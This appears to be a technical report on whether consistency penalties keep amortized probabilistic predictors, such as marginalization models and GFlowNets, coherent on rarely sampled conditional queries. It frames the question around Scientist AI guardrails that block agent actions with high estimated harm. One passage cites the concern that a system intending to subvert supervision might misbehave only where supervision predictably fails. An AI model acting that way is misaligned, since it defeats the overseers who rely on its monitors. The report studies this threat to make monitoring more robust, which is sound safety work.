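# Whether consistency penalties keep a probabilistic predictor coherent on rarely queried conditionals

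## Background: predictors that answer each conditional question separately

A probabilistic predictor answers questions about the world with probabilities. Most practical questions are conditional, such as how likely a leak is given that the relief valve is stuck, or how likely data loss is given that this script runs. Engineers can train a neural network to map each such question directly to a probability without building a full model of the situation. This method is fast and covers any question a user can phrase, but its answers may be inconsistent with one another. One remedy is a consistency penalty, a training loss that grows when sampled answers break the rules of probability. However, training samples only a small fraction of the possible questions, and many questions that matter for safety concern unusual circumstances that the sampling may have missed.

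### Joint, marginal and conditional probability

On any given night at a chemical plant, the relief valve may be stuck (V) and a tank may leak (L). A joint distribution assigns a probability to each of the four combinations of V and L being true or false.

| | L (leak) | not L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| V (valve stuck) | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| not V | 0.004 | 0.976 | 0.980 |
| Total | 0.010 | 0.990 | 1.000 |

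The four inner cells are the joint distribution, and everything else follows from them. The totals are marginal probabilities, and adding cells to get them is called marginalization. For example, the probability of a leak, whatever the state of the valve, is the sum of its column: 0.006 + 0.004 = 0.010.

A conditional probability is computed from only part of the table. Among nights with a stuck valve, the share with a leak is P(L | V) = 0.006 / 0.020 = 0.3. In general, P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x) when P(x) is above zero. If P(x) is zero, the ratio is undefined and the joint distribution does not determine the conditional. Multiplying both sides by P(x) gives the chain rule, P(x and y) = P(x) × P(y | x), which also holds with x and y swapped. Here P(V | L) is 0.6, and both 0.020 × 0.3 and 0.010 × 0.6 equal 0.006.

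The conditionals in the table constrain one another. If P(L | V) rises to 0.5 and both totals stay the same, P(V | L) must become 1, which makes leaks with a working valve impossible. A set of answers is coherent when a single joint distribution yields all of them.

### Amortized prediction

A joint distribution over n yes-or-no statements has 2ⁿ cells, so a full table soon becomes too large to be useful. Thirty statements already need more than a billion cells. Exact Bayesian calculation over rival theories of the world has a similar problem. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) suggest amortized inference, which moves the heavy computation into training by fitting a neural network that estimates the wanted probabilities and then runs quickly.

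At run time such a network receives the texts of x and y and returns one number, q(y | x). It has no stored table of probabilities, and it computes q(L | V) without looking up q(V) or q(L). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a predictor as any function that assigns each allowed query a number strictly between 0 and 1, so the definition does not require the answers to be consistent with one another. All queries share the same weights, so similar questions will often get similar answers, but this does not guarantee that the answers satisfy the laws of probability exactly. The same paper states that the predictor "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution".

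Suppose the network returns these three answers about the plant:

- q(V) = 0.02
- q(L | V) = 0.3
- q(L) = 0.004

An engineer who saw only one of the predictor's three answers would have no reason to object to it. But the first two imply that a stuck valve and a leak occur together on 0.6 percent of nights, while the last implies that leaks of any kind occur on only 0.4 percent, so no joint distribution is consistent with all three.

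Off-the-shelf language models produce contradictions of this kind. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) showed models sixty days of a stock's returns and asked about the days that followed. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers. In one case, which they chose because it was particularly bad, a model gave probability 0.4000 to a return between zero and one standard deviation below zero, and 0.3833 to a return between zero and one standard deviation above. It gave 0.8167 to a return in either range, although the two separate probabilities sum to 0.7833.

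One might hope that enough good data would close such gaps, since all the data come from one world. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a small counterexample. Two authors each write half of a corpus. One asserts a claim and the other denies it, and each uses a characteristic style, say, 60 percent of the time and the other's style for the rest. A network that fits this corpus perfectly gives the claim probability 0.6 when the question comes in the first style and 0.4 when it comes in the second. As predictions about the corpus, both numbers are right. But a user picks a phrasing for convenience, and that choice carries no evidence about the claim, so the deployed network has two different probabilities for one proposition. More data of the same sort would not help. (Dragonevskiy does not claim that this explains every contradiction; those that arise within a single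 phrasing have other causes.)

### The Dutch book theorem

The chain rule and the addition rule each detect particular contradictions, but a list of answers can pass every check that is run and still fit no joint distribution. For example, suppose three alarms each sound with probability 0.5, and a predictor assigns probability 0.9 to each pair disagreeing. These probabilities are possible for any two of the alarms, but not for all three together. At most two of the three pairs can disagree at once, so the three probabilities of disagreement can sum to at most 2, and here they sum to 2.7.

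The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti supplied a test for the whole list at once, which treats each stated probability as a price. A bet on y with stake S costs q(y) × S and pays S if y is true. A bet on y given x works the same way, except that the bookmaker returns the money if x is false. A Dutch book is a set of bets at these prices on which the predictor loses in every possible outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states that prices violating the probability axioms always allow a Dutch book, and that Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955: prices satisfying the axioms never allow one, at least for finite sets of bets. For a finite list of answers, then, no Dutch book exists exactly when some joint distribution fits them.

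A bettor can make a Dutch book against the plant predictor by buying one unit of L at 0.004, selling one unit of L given V at 0.3, and selling 0.3 units of V for a total of 0.006.

| Outcome | L (bought) | L given V (sold) | V (sold) | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V and L | +0.996 | −0.700 | −0.294 | 0.002 |
| V, no leak | −0.004 | +0.300 | −0.294 | 0.002 |
| L, valve fine | +0.996 | 0 | +0.006 | 1.002 |
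| Neither | −0.004 | 0 | +0.006 | 0.002 |

The guaranteed profit of 0.002 is exactly the gap between 0.006 and 0.004.

The theorem also yields a measure. Exploitability is the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked, and it is zero exactly when the answers are coherent. Write pᵢ for the stated probability of event i, bᵢ for the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and Mᵢⱼ for 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. Then, for unconditional events,

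exploitability = max over b with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ].

This is a linear program, so a computer can solve it for lists of moderate size without knowing what actually happened. Exploitability also equals the smallest ε such that moving every answer by at most ε makes the list coherent, a fact that both Andrews and Sarkar and Dragonevskiy rely on. In the stock example, ε is about 0.011. Raising the answers for the two parts and lowering the answer for the union by that amount makes the parts add up to the union.

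Exploitability is harder to interpret for conditional answers. The plant predictor's exploitability is only about 0.0009 (0.002 divided by total stakes of 2.3), yet if the other two answers stay fixed, q(L | V) has to fall from 0.3 to 0.2 or below for the predictor to be coherent. The bet on L given V takes effect on only one night in fifty, so even a serious mistake in that answer earns the bettor very little.

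Philosophers have long argued over whether exposure to a sure loss shows that a person's beliefs are irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the loss follows only if someone places and settles the bets, and an incoherent person can refuse to bet. This dispute matters little for a neural network, because the betting is a way of computing something and the mathematics holds whether or not anyone trades.

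### Guaranteed-safe AI and the Scientist AI predictor

Coherence matters for safety when someone wants to prove things from a predictor's answers. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed AI systems that come with a quantitative guarantee, because they argue that tests alone cannot rule out failures the testers did not find. Three components produce the guarantee. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against the specification relative to the world model. The result may be a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The world model therefore has to predict what would happen after a given output, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that in complicated settings developers will have to learn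 it from data. One option they discuss is a neural network that approximates a Bayesian distribution over theories. A network that answers queries one at a time could fill the same role, but if its answers fit no joint distribution, there is no single world model for the guarantee to refer to.

Scientist AI is a proposed predictor of this kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced it as a non-agentic system, meaning one that predicts without pursuing goals, and LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal, is now building it. The predictor estimates the Bayesian posterior probability of y given x. This posterior comes from weighting explanations of the world by their prior probability and by how well each accounts for a fixed dataset. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes using the predictor as a guardrail on AI agents that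 people do not fully trust. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. In the version by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, harm is a single yes-or-no variable H, so the guardrail compares q(H | action and context) with a threshold.

### Two meanings of "rare"

A rarely queried conditional is one that the training process seldom or never samples. People also use "rare" for a condition x that is itself improbable, which is a fact about the world rather than about the training procedure.

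How often a condition holds does not determine how often training includes questions about it. A stuck valve may be a one-in-fifty event, yet the plant's safety team can put "how likely is a leak, given a stuck valve?" into the training mix ten thousand times. The question "how likely is a leak, given that it is a weekday and the night shift is short by one person?" may never appear in training because nobody thought of that combination, even if it occurs every other week.

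It is normal for most conditional queries to go unsampled. Even a thousand statements, far fewer than natural language contains, give about 1.3 trillion queries about one statement conditional on three others being fixed as true or false. A run that samples a billion of these queries leaves out more than 99.9 percent of them.

Improbable events raise a separate difficulty. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, calls for ways to estimate the probability of AI behaviour that random sampling would almost never turn up. One reason it gives is that a system intending to subvert human supervision might misbehave only in the very rare cases where supervision will predictably fail. This makes q(harm | supervision has failed) an important query for a guardrail, even though its condition might hold in only one run in a million.

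If a query is rarely sampled, designers can fix this by sampling it more often. More sampling does not make an improbable condition x more probable, however, and the chain rule multiplies q(y | x) by q(x). If q(x) is one in a million, changing q(y | x) from 0 to 1 changes the product by only a millionth. A query about harm can easily be both rarely sampled and conditioned on something improbable.

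### Coherence and truth

Suppose a developer delivers a trained predictor and reports a low consistency penalty, measured on sampled queries. What does that low penalty imply about the predictor's answers to queries that were rarely or never sampled, especially queries about harm under a rare condition?

Coherence requires only that a predictor's answers fit together, so a predictor could be perfectly coherent and wrong about everything. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150 percent. No one can make a Dutch book against this forecaster. Likewise, a plant table in which stuck valves almost never cause leaks is as coherent as the one above, but an operator who relied on it would be in danger. In practice, Dragonevskiy found near-zero incoherence together with near-maximal confidence on most items at a model size of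 7 billion parameters, and attributed part of the apparent coherence to degenerate overconfidence.

Scientist AI can also be judged by an intermediate standard, agreement with the Bayesian posterior. The posterior is coherent by construction, but Bengio, Richardson and colleagues note that it can be mistaken if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad.

If a predictor's answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, although the contradiction alone does not show which. Coherence gives only weaker, statistical evidence of accuracy. Across fifteen language models, Andrews and Sarkar found that the more coherent ones tended to forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the models' average exploitability varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 to 0.199, while their Brier scores (the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) ranged only from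 0.197 to 0.216.

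## How a consistency penalty is trained and which queries it samples

A reported penalty value is an average over the queries that a training program happened to sample, so nobody can interpret it without knowing how the program chose them. The basic procedure is simple. The program picks a probability identity, such as the chain rule for a particular x and y, and collects the predictor's answers to the queries in it. It squares the residual, averages over many such identities, and adds the result to the rest of the training loss:

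total loss = anchor term + λ × average squared residual.

The anchor term ties the answers to data, and the weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the anchor term. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many techniques for improving language models, aimed at properties as different as adversarial robustness and factual coherence, are special cases of one such "consistency optimization" procedure. The marginalization model is a detailed worked example for probabilities over many variables.

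### Marginalization models

In *Generative Marginalization Models*, Liu, Ramadge and Adams (2024) wanted a network that could give the probability of any partial description of an object in a single run. The object is a list of D variables, such as the pixels of an image or the letters of a text, each with K possible values. A partial description fixes some of the variables and replaces the rest with a "missing" symbol. An autoregressive model, which predicts one variable at a time, may need D runs to compute such a probability.

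Their model has two networks. The marginal network, p_θ, takes a partial description and returns its log probability. The conditional network, p_φ, takes a partial description and returns a probability for each possible value of one more variable. At the chemical plant, the marginal network would return the log probability of a stuck valve, or of a stuck valve together with a leak, while the conditional network would return the probability of a leak given a stuck valve.

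Nothing in the architecture forces the two networks to agree. One could train them to obey the sum rule, under which the probability of a partial description equals the total probability of its K possible extensions by one variable. But each check would take K runs of the marginal network, which is slow when K is large. Liu and colleagues instead use K separate chain-rule identities, one for each extension:

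p_θ(known part) × p_φ(next value | known part) = p_θ(known part and next value).

The consistency error is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. Because the conditional network's K probabilities sum to one, the K identities together imply the sum rule.

To sample an identity, the program draws a complete object x from a distribution q(x), an order σ of the variables from a distribution q(σ), and a step d between 1 and D. The first d − 1 variables in the order become the known part, the next one is the variable to predict, and the program marks the rest as missing. Liu and colleagues draw orders and steps uniformly, and draw x from the data or from the model itself. (Here q is a sampling distribution, unrelated to the predictor's answer q(y | x).)

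When data is available, training has two stages. The first stage fits the conditional network by maximum likelihood, hiding some variables of each training object and scoring the network's predictions of them. The second stage holds the conditional network fixed and fits the marginal network to it by minimizing the consistency error. Maximizing the marginal network's likelihood directly works badly because its outputs need not sum to one, so the likelihood can grow without limit as the network gives everything a higher probability. Even with a loss that avoids this problem, training both networks together on handwritten digits took about 80 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 20 for two-stage training.

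A low final penalty after two-stage training does not show that the conditional network is accurate, because the second stage changes only the marginal answers. If the conditional network badly underestimates the chance of a leak given a stuck valve, the marginal network learns to match that estimate and the penalty still falls. The penalty may also be unable to reach zero, because multiplying the conditional network's answers along two different orders can give two different joint probabilities, in which case no marginal network can satisfy every identity.

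### How many identities a run can sample

Liu and colleagues count K^D × D! × D × K constraints by multiplying the numbers of complete objects, orders, steps and possible next values. This formula counts many identities more than once, because the order within the known part does not change the identity. For two-valued variables, there are D × 2 × 3^(D−1) distinct identities, since there are D choices for the next variable, two for its value, and three for each of the other D−1 variables (true, false or missing).

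| D (with K = 2) | K^D × D! × D × K | Distinct identities | Largest fraction that 10 million draws can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 288 | 54 | all |
| 10 | 7.4 × 10¹⁰ | 393,660 | all |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹⁰ | 3.4 × 10⁴⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁴³ |

Ten million draws is realistic. Liu and colleagues used about 10.1 million on a physics problem with 100 two-valued variables, training for 19,800 steps with 512 samples per step. Any success on the identities that were not sampled has to come from generalization.

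The draws are also spread very unevenly. With uniform orders and steps, the chance of drawing one particular identity with k known variables is

1/D × 1/C(D, k) × 1/(D − k) × q(known part and next value),

where C(D, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables out of D. The last factor matters most for rare events. If the program draws x from data, it samples identities that condition on an event in proportion to how often the event occurs in the data. A rare condition then automatically becomes a rarely queried one.

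Suppose two of twenty yes-or-no variables are a trigger R, which occurs in one case in a thousand, and a harm H, which follows in half of those cases. Each draw has a chance of 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/19 × 0.0005, or about 6.6 × 10⁻⁸, of selecting the identity that tests the probability of H given only R. Ten million draws would include it 0.66 times on average. If the program instead set every variable by a coin flip, the average would be about 330.

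Most combinations of twenty real variables never occur, however, so a network that trains equally on every combination coin flips can produce uses most of its capacity on unrealistic inputs. Liu and colleagues say that the choice of q(x) hardly mattered on a simple synthetic problem, but that a uniform distribution is a bad choice for real data if the user cares about realistic inputs. They recommend matching q(x) to the distribution on which the marginals will be used. A designer who already suspects a particular trigger can set R to true in half the draws and keep the other variables realistic, but this doesn't help with triggers that nobody has thought of.

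### What Liu and colleagues measured

Liu and colleagues tested the marginal network on images, molecules and text. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the self-consistency error averaged about 0.3 in log probability, which is a factor of about 1.35 in probability if the logarithms are natural. The network's log probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.945 on Wikipedia text with those of the best slow model that could answer the same queries. The marginal network took half a second on a batch of photographs that took the slow model 40 minutes.

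Correlation is a lenient measure here because it stays the same if every answer is too high by the same factor. Liu and colleagues also screened the test batches so that no two inputs had similar log probabilities, requiring a gap of at least 10 for photographs and text. A gap of 10 in natural logarithms is a factor of about 22,000, so an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten would hardly lower the correlation. That may be good enough for ranking molecules, but a guardrail that compares a harm probability with a threshold needs the probability itself to be accurate.

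The test inputs were mostly realistic too. Liu and colleagues took held-out examples, hid parts of them, and in some tests had a model fill the gaps. In one of a few harder tests, after training on text of 250 characters, the correlation was still 0.944 on text of 300 characters, although the absolute errors grew. In another, which paired a drug molecule with a light-sensing molecule, the marginal network gave the drug the higher probability 74 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the slow model. Liu and colleagues warn users not to trust the estimates on inputs far from the training data.

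Errors on improbable inputs are easier to measure in a synthetic test, where the true probabilities are known. One such test used points on a checkerboard, each written as 32 bits, and points on light squares were ten billion times less probable than points on dark ones. A model that learned from samples had a mean squared error in log probability of 0.53 on dark squares and 2.5 on light ones. A model that had access to the target probabilities and sampled its identities uniformly had errors of 0.0033 and 0.0076. Both models had larger errors on the light squares. They differed in more than their sampling, so the test doesn't show how much uniform sampling helped.

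### Training without data, and the link to flow networks

In physics there are often no data to learn from, but a formula gives the relative probability of each complete configuration. In this setting, Liu and colleagues train both networks at once. The anchor term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the marginal network's distribution is from the target, and the consistency error is added with a weight λ. They set λ to 4 in their main experiments and found that a wide range of small values worked best. With a large λ, the consistency error fell close to zero early in training but the networks then fitted the target poorly, so a predictor with a lower consistency error can be a worse model. They suggest that becoming consistent so early left the networks too little flexibility.

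da Silva, Mesquita and Lahlou (2026), in *Particle GFlowNets*, proved that marginalization models are equivalent to a type of generative flow network, or GFlowNet. A GFlowNet builds objects piece by piece and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given reward. It assigns a "flow" to every partial object, like the amount of water passing through a junction of pipes. The detailed-balance condition says that for any step from s to s′,

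flow(s) × P(step forward from s to s′) = flow(s′) × P(step back from s′ to s).

If the order of the pieces is fixed, each partial object has only one predecessor, so the backward probability is 1 and the detailed-balance condition becomes the chain rule. A partial object's flow divided by the total flow is its marginal probability. The consistency error of Liu and colleagues is then the standard detailed-balance loss with one step sampled at a time, so findings about GFlowNet losses apply to it.

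da Silva and colleagues also found a bias in the joint training method. Estimating the KL term requires samples from the marginal network. Liu and colleagues obtain them by repeatedly erasing some variables of an object and redrawing them with the conditional network. Such samples follow the marginal network's distribution only if the two networks are already consistent, so until then the anchor term is biased. Liu and colleagues had observed close agreement between the networks in their experiments, and had suggested reweighting the samples if the networks disagree strongly. da Silva and colleagues propose removing the KL term. They fix the flow of every complete object at exactly its reward and minimize the consistency error alone, with a q(x) that gives every complete object some chance of selection.

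For the intermediate steps in their own method, da Silva and colleagues remove a random number of pieces from a finished object. This number follows a truncated Poisson distribution with mean log d, where d is the number of pieces in the object, so for an object of 128 pieces the mean is about five. Nearly all the sampled identities therefore concern almost complete objects. An identity that conditions on a single piece has a nonzero chance of being sampled, but in practice it will never appear.

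### A larger test on lattices

Du, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Lattice Thermodynamics*, used joint training with λ = 100 throughout to model magnets and a copper–gold alloy. The strictness of the penalty depends on its weight relative to the anchor term, whose size varies from system to system, so this λ does not mean the penalty was 25 times as strict as it was for Liu and colleagues, who used λ = 4.

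Du and colleagues judged the models mainly by physical quantities. For a 16-atom piece of the alloy, they could list all 65,536 configurations, and the model's free energies (which depend on the total probability weight of all configurations) matched the exact values almost perfectly. Larger systems were harder to model. In a magnet of 20 × 20 spins without an external field, most spins line up at low temperature, with up and down equally likely. The model trained directly on that size found both states roughly but did not reproduce their statistics. Its normalized effective sample size, which would equal 1 if the model matched the target exactly, was often below 0.5 at low temperatures and strong fields.

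On a smaller 10 × 10 magnet, a version built on a graph neural network suffered mode collapse at low temperature, so its samples missed part of the distribution. The consistency penalty cannot detect this kind of omission, because a distribution in which the spins always line up upwards satisfies every identity even though it leaves out the half of cases in which they line up downwards.

### Residuals in probabilities or in logarithms

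*Beyond Squared Error* (2024) lists five components of a GFlowNet training objective, including the function that turns a residual into a loss and, among the first four, the sampling weights. It notes that most existing algorithms specify only one or two of those four. For rare harms, it is equally important whether the residual is the difference between the two sides of an identity (an additive residual) or the difference between their logarithms.

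Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with a harm probability above 1 in 10,000, and the predictor gives these answers about a proposed action:

- q(R) = 0.001 for a rare trigger
- q(H | R) = 0.5 for harm if the trigger occurs
- q(H | not R) = 0.00001 for harm otherwise
- q(H) = 0.00006 for harm overall

The guardrail uses only the last answer and allows the action. But the other three imply a harm probability of 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.00001, or about 0.00051, which is five times the threshold. The additive residual is 0.00045, and its square is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The log residual is ln(0.00051 / 0.00006), or about 2.1. The table compares this contradiction with a small disagreement about a common event and with a disagreement about an event too improbable to affect any decision.

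| The two sides | Squared additive residual | Squared log residual |
|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger: 0.00051 and 0.00006 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.6 |
| Common event: 0.52 and 0.50 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0015 |
| Negligible event: 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹³ | 8 × 10⁻²⁵ | 5.3 |

With additive residuals, the penalty for the harmless disagreement over the common event is about 2,000 times as large as the penalty for the contradiction that misleads the guardrail. With log residuals, the penalty for that contradiction is about 3,000 times as large as the penalty for the harmless disagreement. But the disagreement over the negligible event then gets a slightly larger penalty than either, so some of the training may go toward reducing differences that don't matter.

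The additive penalty also does little to correct the error during training. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025) observes that when a network predicts a log flow that is too low, the gradient of the additive loss nearly vanishes. Here too, if the network computes each probability by applying the logistic function to a raw score, the gradient on the score behind q(H) is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 0.01 for the lower answer in the common-event example. The gradient on the score behind q(H | R) is about four times as large and pushes q(H | R) down. So if 0.5 is correct, the additive penalty pushes harder on the correct answer than on the wrong one. With log residuals, both gradients have magnitudes between 2 and 5, and the push on q(H) is about twice as strong as the push on q(H | R).

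There is a general reason why additive residuals constrain rare conditions so weakly. Suppose the predictor has to satisfy the chain rule for R and H only to within a tolerance ε:

| q(R and H) − q(R) × q(H | R) | ≤ ε.

Dividing by q(R) shows that q(H | R) may differ from q(R and H) / q(R) by as much as ε / q(R). With q(R) = 0.001, a tolerance of 0.0005 allows an error of 0.5. If the correct answer is 0.5, the predictor can then give anything from 0 to 1. Limiting the error to 0.05 requires a tolerance of 0.00005, or a squared residual of at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. A tolerance on the log residual limits the relative error in q(H | R) however small q(R) is, provided that the other two answers are right. (What follows for queries that the penalty does not sample is a separate matter, and needs its own derivation.)

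Logarithms become unstable near zero, so designers often add a small constant to both sides before taking logs. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021) does this to give more weight to errors on large flows, and sets the constant close to the smallest possible reward. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) describes a similar constant that reduces the importance of flows smaller than itself. A constant that is too large can undo the benefit of logarithms. In the rare-trigger example, adding 0.01 to both sides shrinks the squared log residual from 4.6 to about 0.002. Anyone evaluating a low log penalty should therefore compare this constant with the harm threshold.

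The choice of identity also matters. The example works partly because harm is very unlikely without the trigger. If q(H | not R) were 0.05, changing q(H | R) from 0.5 to 0 would lower the implied overall probability only from 0.05045 to 0.04995, a log residual of 0.01. To test q(H | R) in that case, the program has to sample the chain rule for R and H, which excludes harm that occurs without the trigger.

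Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes a penalty that covers more than one identity. The program queries the probabilities of a batch of related events and uses their exploitability as the loss, so the loss penalizes every contradiction within the batch. But a contradiction about a rare event adds little to the loss, as in the plant example. Andrews presents such penalties as a complement to other training signals.

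### Choosing the queries, the weight and the anchor

A program can also sample queries from the model's own distribution. In *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer the hidden parameters of a scientific model from observations. Their penalty is the variance, across parameter values, of the log ratio between the two sides of Bayes' rule. They draw those values from the network's current posterior because they expect values there to contribute most to the penalty.

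Sampling queries from the predictor itself is risky for rare harms. If the predictor wrongly gives a trigger a probability of one in a billion, sampling will almost never draw the trigger, and so will almost never draw the queries that could expose the mistake. Sampling from data avoids this loop but still undersamples rare triggers. Dragonevskiy tried another option, an adversary that looks for the most exploitable answers. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) proves that a self-consistency loss for language models carries over to new queries, but only in expectation and only for queries from the same distribution as the training queries, so the guarantee still depends on how those queries are sampled.

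Whichever queries the program samples, the penalty needs a fixed reference, such as a known likelihood (the probability of the observations given the parameters). Mishra and colleagues show that when the likelihood is known, only the true posterior minimizes their loss. If the network has to learn the likelihood too, it can also reach the minimum with a useless solution that makes the observations equally likely under all parameters, so the posterior always equals the prior. At the plant, such a predictor would ignore every condition and still be perfectly coherent, for example by giving a leak probability 0.01 whether or not the valve is stuck.

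Dragonevskiy saw similar failures in language models. The first experiment combined a loss on known facts with an additive penalty at λ = 1, and two of the four runs collapsed. Some of the collapsed answers were 0.5 for every statement, while others were extreme and mutually consistent but no longer tracked the truth. A second experiment lowered λ to 0.3 and added a Brier score, with weight 0.5, on the penalized statements whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs then met the stability criterion. Four other runs kept λ at 1 with the same Brier term and also performed well, which suggests that adding this term mattered more than lowering λ.

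Dragonevskiy could apply this anchor only to statements with known answers, and left statements about fictional objects unanchored. Questions about rare harms often have few known answers. If R occurs in one case in a thousand, a dataset of 10,000 cases contains about ten with R, and only those bear directly on q(H | R).

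## What a small loss implies for queries seldom or never sampled

Suppose a developer reports an average squared log residual of 10⁻⁴. The root-mean-square residual is then 0.01, so the two sides of a typical sampled identity differ by about one percent. Write μ for the training query distribution, μ(i) for the chance that one draw selects identity i, and r(i) for that identity's log residual. The loss is

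L = Σ μ(i) × r(i)²,

a sum of terms that are never negative. Every guarantee that needs no further assumption comes from the fact that no part of such a sum can exceed the whole.

### Bounds that follow from the average alone

Identities with residuals above t can make up at most L/t² of the draws, because a larger share would push the average loss above L on its own. With L = 10⁻⁴, at most 1 percent of draws can have residuals above 0.1 (a disagreement of roughly 10 percent), and at most about 0.02 percent can have disagreements of more than a factor of two.

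That leaves open which identities fall in the bad 0.02 percent. For one particular identity of mass m, meaning that each draw has a chance m of selecting it, the term m × r² cannot exceed L, so

|r| ≤ √(L / m).

The table applies this to L = 10⁻⁴. Residuals are in nats (natural-log units), so one nat is a factor of about 2.7.

| Mass m of the identity | Largest possible residual (nats) | As a factor |
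|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 2.7 |
| 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ (harm given the rare trigger, coin-flip sampling) | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 22,000 |
| 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ (the same identity, sampling from data) | 39 | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

A predictor can come very close to these limits. For example, it could satisfy every identity except those for harm and no harm given R, each of mass 10⁻⁶, and answer q(H | R) = 0.000023 where its other answers imply 0.5. The identity for harm would then contribute 10⁻⁴ to the loss. The identity for no harm would add only half a percent to that, because q(not H | R) would be almost 1 instead of 0.5, an error of 0.69 nats. To guarantee agreement within a factor of two at this mass, the developer would need a loss below 5 × 10⁻⁷, about 200 times lower than the reported loss.

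The same reasoning covers a user whose questions follow some other distribution ν. Each identity's weight under ν is at most the largest ratio ν/μ times its weight under μ, so the average squared residual under ν is at most

L × (largest value of ν(i) / μ(i)).

Suppose one training draw in a thousand involves the trigger R, and a user asks only questions involving R, in the same proportions as in training. The ratio is then 1,000, so the average squared residual is at most 0.1, which corresponds to a typical disagreement of about 37 percent. That may be tolerable for someone who asks many different questions about R and cares about the average. Averaging does not help a guardrail that runs the same query before every action. Its ν is concentrated on one identity, so the ratio is 1/m and the bound is the one in the table. If μ gives an identity no mass, the ratio is infinite and L does not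 bound its residual.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, use the same ratio in a guarantee about the whole learned distribution. They compare the objects a GFlowNet produces with the objects it should produce, and prove that

KL divergence in both directions, added together ≤ c × √(ρ × L).

Here ρ is the largest ratio ν/μ, and ν is concentrated on the steps that the learned process visits too often or too rarely. The factor c is the total of these errors in frequency, at most about twice the number of steps in an object. The result also holds for marginalization models if the designer fixes the flow of every complete object at its reward. Hu and colleagues call their bound "valid but vacuous" when training never samples a step on which the two processes differ. They also note that nobody can compute ν in practice. More positively, the undated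 paper *Convergences guarantees of GFlowNets* shows that the quantity one popular GFlowNet loss minimizes is an upper bound on the KL divergence to the target.

A small average loss with good coverage implies a good overall distribution, but it does not guarantee that rare harms have the right probability. For objects with 20 steps and the best possible coverage, L = 10⁻⁴ gives a worst-case divergence of 40 × 0.01 = 0.4. A model that put the probability of a harm at 0.000005 when it should be 0.0005 could add as little as 0.0023 to the divergence.

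*Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this mismatch. A tree has a million leaves that should all be equally probable, and the model gives one of them only a fraction ε of its correct probability. The total variation distance, which is the largest error in the probability of any event, is about one in a million however small ε is. The squared log residual at that leaf is (ln ε)², which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. Lei and colleagues treat this as a defect because an almost perfect model can produce huge training losses. It is an advantage for someone worried about a rare harm, provided that training draws the leaf. If training draws leaves uniformly and the model understates this one by a factor of 22,000, the average loss is again 10⁻⁴.

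### The reported loss is itself an estimate

These bounds all use the true average over μ, but a developer can report only an average over draws from μ. If a set of identities has total mass 10⁻⁶, the probability that 100,000 independent draws all miss it is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 90 percent. If the residuals in that set were 100 nats, the true loss would be at least 0.01, but about nine in ten reported averages would include none of the set's contribution.

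Fresh draws, on which the network has not trained, allow a firmer claim about how often violations occur. A violation here is any residual above a threshold fixed in advance. If violations have total mass p, then n draws contain none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n, so n draws without a violation bound the violating mass by about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. Three million such draws lower the bound to 10⁻⁶, which is feasible. Lowering it below the mass of the trigger identity under data sampling would take about 45 million.

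Limiting how often violations occur does not limit L, because log residuals can be arbitrarily large. A designer can cap them by forcing every answer to be at least 10⁻⁹, so that no chain-rule residual exceeds about 41 nats. Even then, after 100,000 draws with no violations, the unseen violations could add 3 × 10⁻⁵ × 41², or about 0.05, to the true average, which is 500 times the loss in the example.

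Lei and colleagues turn the same counting argument into a certificate for GFlowNets. An auditor draws m complete construction paths starting from the target distribution and n from the model, and finds no log residual above c on any of them. With confidence 1 − 2α, the total variation distance is then at most

exp(2c) − 1 + ln(1/α)/m + ln(1/α)/n.

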